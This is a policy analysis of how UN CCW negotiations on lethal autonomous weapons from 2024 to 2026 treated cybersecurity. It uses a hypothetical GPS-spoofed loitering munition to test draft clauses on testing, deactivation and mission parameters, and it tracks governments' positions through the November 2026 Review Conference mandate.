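A government's checks on its own weapons can produce unwelcome findings if the people who test a weapon are independent of those who buy it. Gilmore's critical review, for instance, came from the Pentagon's testing office. A government that has no such office, or that keeps test findings from commanders, would get much less from the same list of good practices.

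Foreign inspectors would have a harder job than those who count missiles, because a weapon's resistance to hacking is not visible from outside and an inspection of its code may be out of date after the next update. A ban would have the same problem, since inspectors would have to search for the same flaws to decide which weapons it covered. A binding duty to protect weapons would be more workable if it required states to test them against a simulated attacker and declare that they had done so. Other governments would then at least know which states had promised to run the test, although the declaration would not prove that the test was good.

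Investigators would have similar trouble after a strike. A government could blame enemy spoofing for the deaths in the village, and outsiders could hardly disprove it while that government held the flight records. The six governments called it good practice to report incidents that may involve violations, but did not specify who should receive the reports.

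## 2024 to 2026: cybersecurity in the rolling text, the final report and the new mandate

From 2024 to 2026 the expert group drafted elements of a possible instrument on LAWS. The December 2025 draft has no clause on cyber-security and does not contain the words "cyber", "hacking", "spoofing", "interference" or "safeguards". A few of its general clauses would still have given the village in the earlier example some protection. In September 2026 the group cut or loosened several of these clauses to get a report that every government could accept.

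### How the drafts dealt with interference

The group's chair from 2024, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, combined governments' proposals into a draft called the rolling text and revised it as they argued. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions of 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025, with partial revisions during the March and September 2025 sessions. The version of 18 December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains wording on which the group had "provisionally found consensus". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the last session, the Chair issued another version on 5 June 2026 and put it into a draft report on 7 July. Governments received a revised draft on 3 September, with a day and a half left to agree on it.

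The December text repeats some of the Guiding Principles. Principle (e), on legal review, reappears almost unchanged, as does the rule that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Principle (f) has no counterpart, possibly because governments saw no need to repeat a sentence that nobody disputed.

Under the text, states should prevent two other causes of error: "unintended bias", including bias in data sets, and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. The term "unintended bias" does not quite cover an intruder who deliberately mislabels training images, although a team that checks its labels for accidental errors may also find planted ones. Work on automation bias could help an operator question a display that reports farmland when the screen shows rooftops.

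The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, proposed two additions: a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, and a rule limiting the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC warns that armed groups may acquire or modify anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which is also a subject of principle (f), but it too asks for no cyber-security clause or other protection for a weapon's software or signals.

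### The December clauses and the spoofed munition

The loitering munition counts as a LAWS under the December text because it picks out an individual truck by itself, even though the operator chose the square and the class of target.

Clause III.2 prohibits the use of LAWS whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". It would have ruled out the attack if the commander knew that the enemy had a spoofing transmitter near the road and that the munition could not reject counterfeit signals, because nobody could then have predicted where the munition would be half an hour later. If the commander did not know this, the answer depends on whether the clause refers to what the commander could anticipate or to what the weapon would actually do. Only the second reading would prohibit the attack. Governments that judge a decision on the information available at the time, as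 the United States does, would presumably choose the first.

Under clause III.7B, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The area limit and the perimeter in clause III.7E do not help when the munition's position data is wrong.

A time limit could protect the village. Suppose the enemy starts spoofing at launch and shifts the false position by two metres a second. The village lies three kilometres beyond the edge of the square, so the displaced square reaches it after 25 minutes. A munition that had to destroy itself after 20 minutes would never attack there. The enemy could shift the signal faster, but that would be easier to detect. However, the clause sets no maximum duration, and a commander who wants to catch a convoy has good reason to choose a long one. The limit on engagements makes no difference to a munition with a single warhead.

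Clause III.7C would not have covered the attack, because spoofing leaves the mission parameters as the operator entered them. Under the clause, states are to ensure that the system cannot significantly modify those parameters without human intervention, for instance through machine learning during the flight.

Read literally, the clause does not cover hijacking either, because an intruder who sends a new target over the data link is a human who has intervened. Adding "authorised" before "human" would have closed this gap.

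Türkiye made the gap for spoofing more explicit on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, it understood the later version of the clause as allowing autonomous functions within human-authorised parameters, "including for self-protection and navigation". The spoofed munition was navigating by itself within authorised parameters. The transcript is machine-generated, but Türkiye was reading a prepared statement and asked for the written text to be posted on the convention's website.

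Clause III.7D, on deactivation, would have helped only if an operator or the munition's own software detected the error. A munition that shut down whenever its position sources gave conflicting readings would satisfy the clause, but so would one with a timer, or with a remote switch that the enemy could jam.

Testing under clause IV.4 offers the best chance of finding the problem early. Under the clause, states should run "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use and make sure that operators understand its limitations. A simulation that included spoofing would reveal the weak receiver before deployment, but the clause does not expressly require one. The clause is also worded only as a "should", and its opening words separate it from states' legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the group in March to delete those opening words so that the measures could become the basis for legal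 rules.

Existing law may require more than the rolling text does. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that an attacker must verify the particular object under attack, not just its category. Mobile rocket launchers may be lawful targets, but the attacker must still establish whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van. In the village, the operator had decided only that army trucks on that road were lawful targets. Choosing an empty square was the precaution against misidentified lorries, and spoofing removed it. On this reading, reliable position data are arguably part of verifying the target, and a state could have a duty to protect them even though no clause of the rolling text mentions spoofing.

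### What the group cut in September 2026

The July draft report went further than the December text. According to the ICRC, it required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and it also required traceability and explainability. Testing was to cover "realistic and variable operational environments". On 2 September Mexico welcomed the new terms and wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026).

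These words would have given governments their best opportunity to demand protection against interference. Target-recognition software that an enemy can fool with a painted panel is hardly reliable. Spoofed navigation is harder to call a reliability failure, because the software may still recognise trucks perfectly after spoofing sends the weapon to the wrong place. If traceability meant keeping a record of the munition's sensor readings, that record might have helped investigators work out after a strike whether spoofing had occurred.

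Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms of IHL and had no shared interpretation. The United Nations transcript for 3 September shows that the Chair tried to keep them by adding explanations. None of the changes the Chair listed that morning concerned cyber-security. The terms were dropped on the last night. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the references missing from the final report, along with design, development and ethical considerations. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final report is dated 4 September, though the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September.

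| Provision in the drafts | Outcome |
|---|---|
| States refrain from making, acquiring or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL | The Chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
| Only military objects as targets | The restriction to objects military by nature was gone by July, according to the ICRC |
| Limits on targets, duration and area | Kept |
| Deactivation | Kept, as far as feasible |
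| No significant change of mission parameters by the system | Missing, according to France |
| Review of modified weapons | Missing, according to France |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Missing, according to Human Rights Watch |

France gave its list of gaps the following week, at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine-generated transcript, records that France also listed the technical characteristics of tests as missing. Türkiye was still discussing the clause on mission parameters on the afternoon of 4 September, so the group seems to have dropped it that evening. Losing that clause matters little for spoofing, but losing the detail on testing is worse, because a realistic test was the most likely way to discover the weak receiver.

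According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the measures that remained were that weapons should operate under a responsible human chain of command, within suitable limits, and that states should guard against biased data and automation bias. The article mentions no measure against hacking or spoofing. It also cites a later ICRC paper, which reported that a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably had broad support but did not reach the final text.

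Now that design and development have been removed, the new elements mainly concern use and hardly overlap with principle (f), which covers development and acquisition. Legal review still connects the two stages, but the new text offers little else to guide a ministry deciding whether to pay for a better receiver.

A late change to paragraph 25 may work the other way. The paragraph now describes a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the looser wording could cover a whole network of sensors and software whose makeup changes from one attack to the next, and that states may have to conduct legal reviews of such components. The Chair thought the new wording meant the same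 as the old. If Sari is right, reviewers would have a reason to examine a distant sensor that an enemy could corrupt, as well as the munition that acts on its data.

The paragraph also excludes weapons when the people who plan or carry out the attack choose the specific target and the time. A guided missile that an officer aims at a particular bridge is therefore not a LAWS, although a false GPS signal could send it into the same village.

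### Where governments stood

Austria criticised the result most openly. It told the preparatory meeting that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. It had already regretted the loss of the paragraph on manufacturing. The Chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had; deleting the paragraph avoided the choice between the two words. Armenia wanted the text to cover transfers and the risk of diversion, which are closely related to proliferation, a risk covered by principle (f).

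Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It regarded human control as an important means of complying with IHL, but wanted each state to decide what forms it should take. This position would change little in how principle (f) already deals with hacking. Austria warned at the same meeting against a "myriad of national approaches".

Both views have some merit for cybersecurity. Some variety in protective methods is useful, because if every army used the same software, one flaw would expose them all. But this is not a reason to let each state decide how rigorously to test its weapons, since villagers at risk from a munition have the same interest in good testing whichever army launches it.

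Türkiye stated that nothing in the report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Without these, other governments could hardly check a weapon for a planted trigger and would have to rely on its owner's word. Türkiye also noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I and would conduct legal reviews only in accordance with its own obligations. The report's promise that states "must" review their weapons may therefore bind states to different things, or bind some of them to nothing new.

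Other governments suggested ways of continuing the group's work that could include cyber-security. The United States wanted more time to work out when states should review a modified weapon, a question that matters for software updates. It also proposed technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India said that the new elements "build upon and concretize" the Guiding Principles, and wanted states to discuss how they apply both nationally. If the group took this up, participants could ask governments what they had done about principle (f), though governments would not have to answer.

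### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiating a treaty had grown by then. In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement in favour of negotiations based on the rolling text, which Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes as a high point of that session. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the figure at 98 midway through the conference, though supporting a binding instrument is not quite the same as supporting immediate negotiations.

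The UN General Assembly cannot make the CCW parties negotiate, but its resolution 80/57 called on them to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation". On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a draft resolution urging the parties to move on to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, 日本時事新聞 reports.

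Governments were far apart when the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The United States proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of meetings in 2027 to write a draft protocol within a year.

The United States argued that states could apply a non-binding text immediately and revise it as technology and military practice changed. This argument has some force for cybersecurity, because a rule requiring a particular kind of encryption would soon be out of date. But a treaty could instead require testing against a simulated attacker and leave the methods to engineers.

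Japan had taken a position closer to the American one in views it sent to the UN in May 2024, asking for effective rules rather than legally binding provisions. It thought that states with advanced technology had to take part. A protocol without those states would not cover their weapons or any weak receivers in them.

The talks ran into the early hours of 21 November. The parties could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, but they endorsed the elements and agreed on a mandate. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, quotes the conference president, Julien Thoni, as saying that some countries objected to the word "negotiate" and that the parties settled on "elaborate".

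Under the new mandate, the group will write an instrument, whereas before it only had to formulate elements of one. It must still work by consensus and "without prejudging" the instrument's nature. It will examine how existing IHL applies to LAWS, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. It will then recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

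日本時事新聞's summary of the conference's final document does not list cyber-security among these tasks. The group could still discuss it as a measure that helps states comply with IHL, if a delegation raises it. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and again asked for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. It cited evidence that AI can act beyond the control of its developers and users, which is a different danger from an enemy taking that control away.

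The group will meet for ten days in 2027, from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. The Chair will brief the parties at their meeting from 10 to 12 November that year, and the group's report, with its recommendation on legal form, is due at their 2028 meeting.
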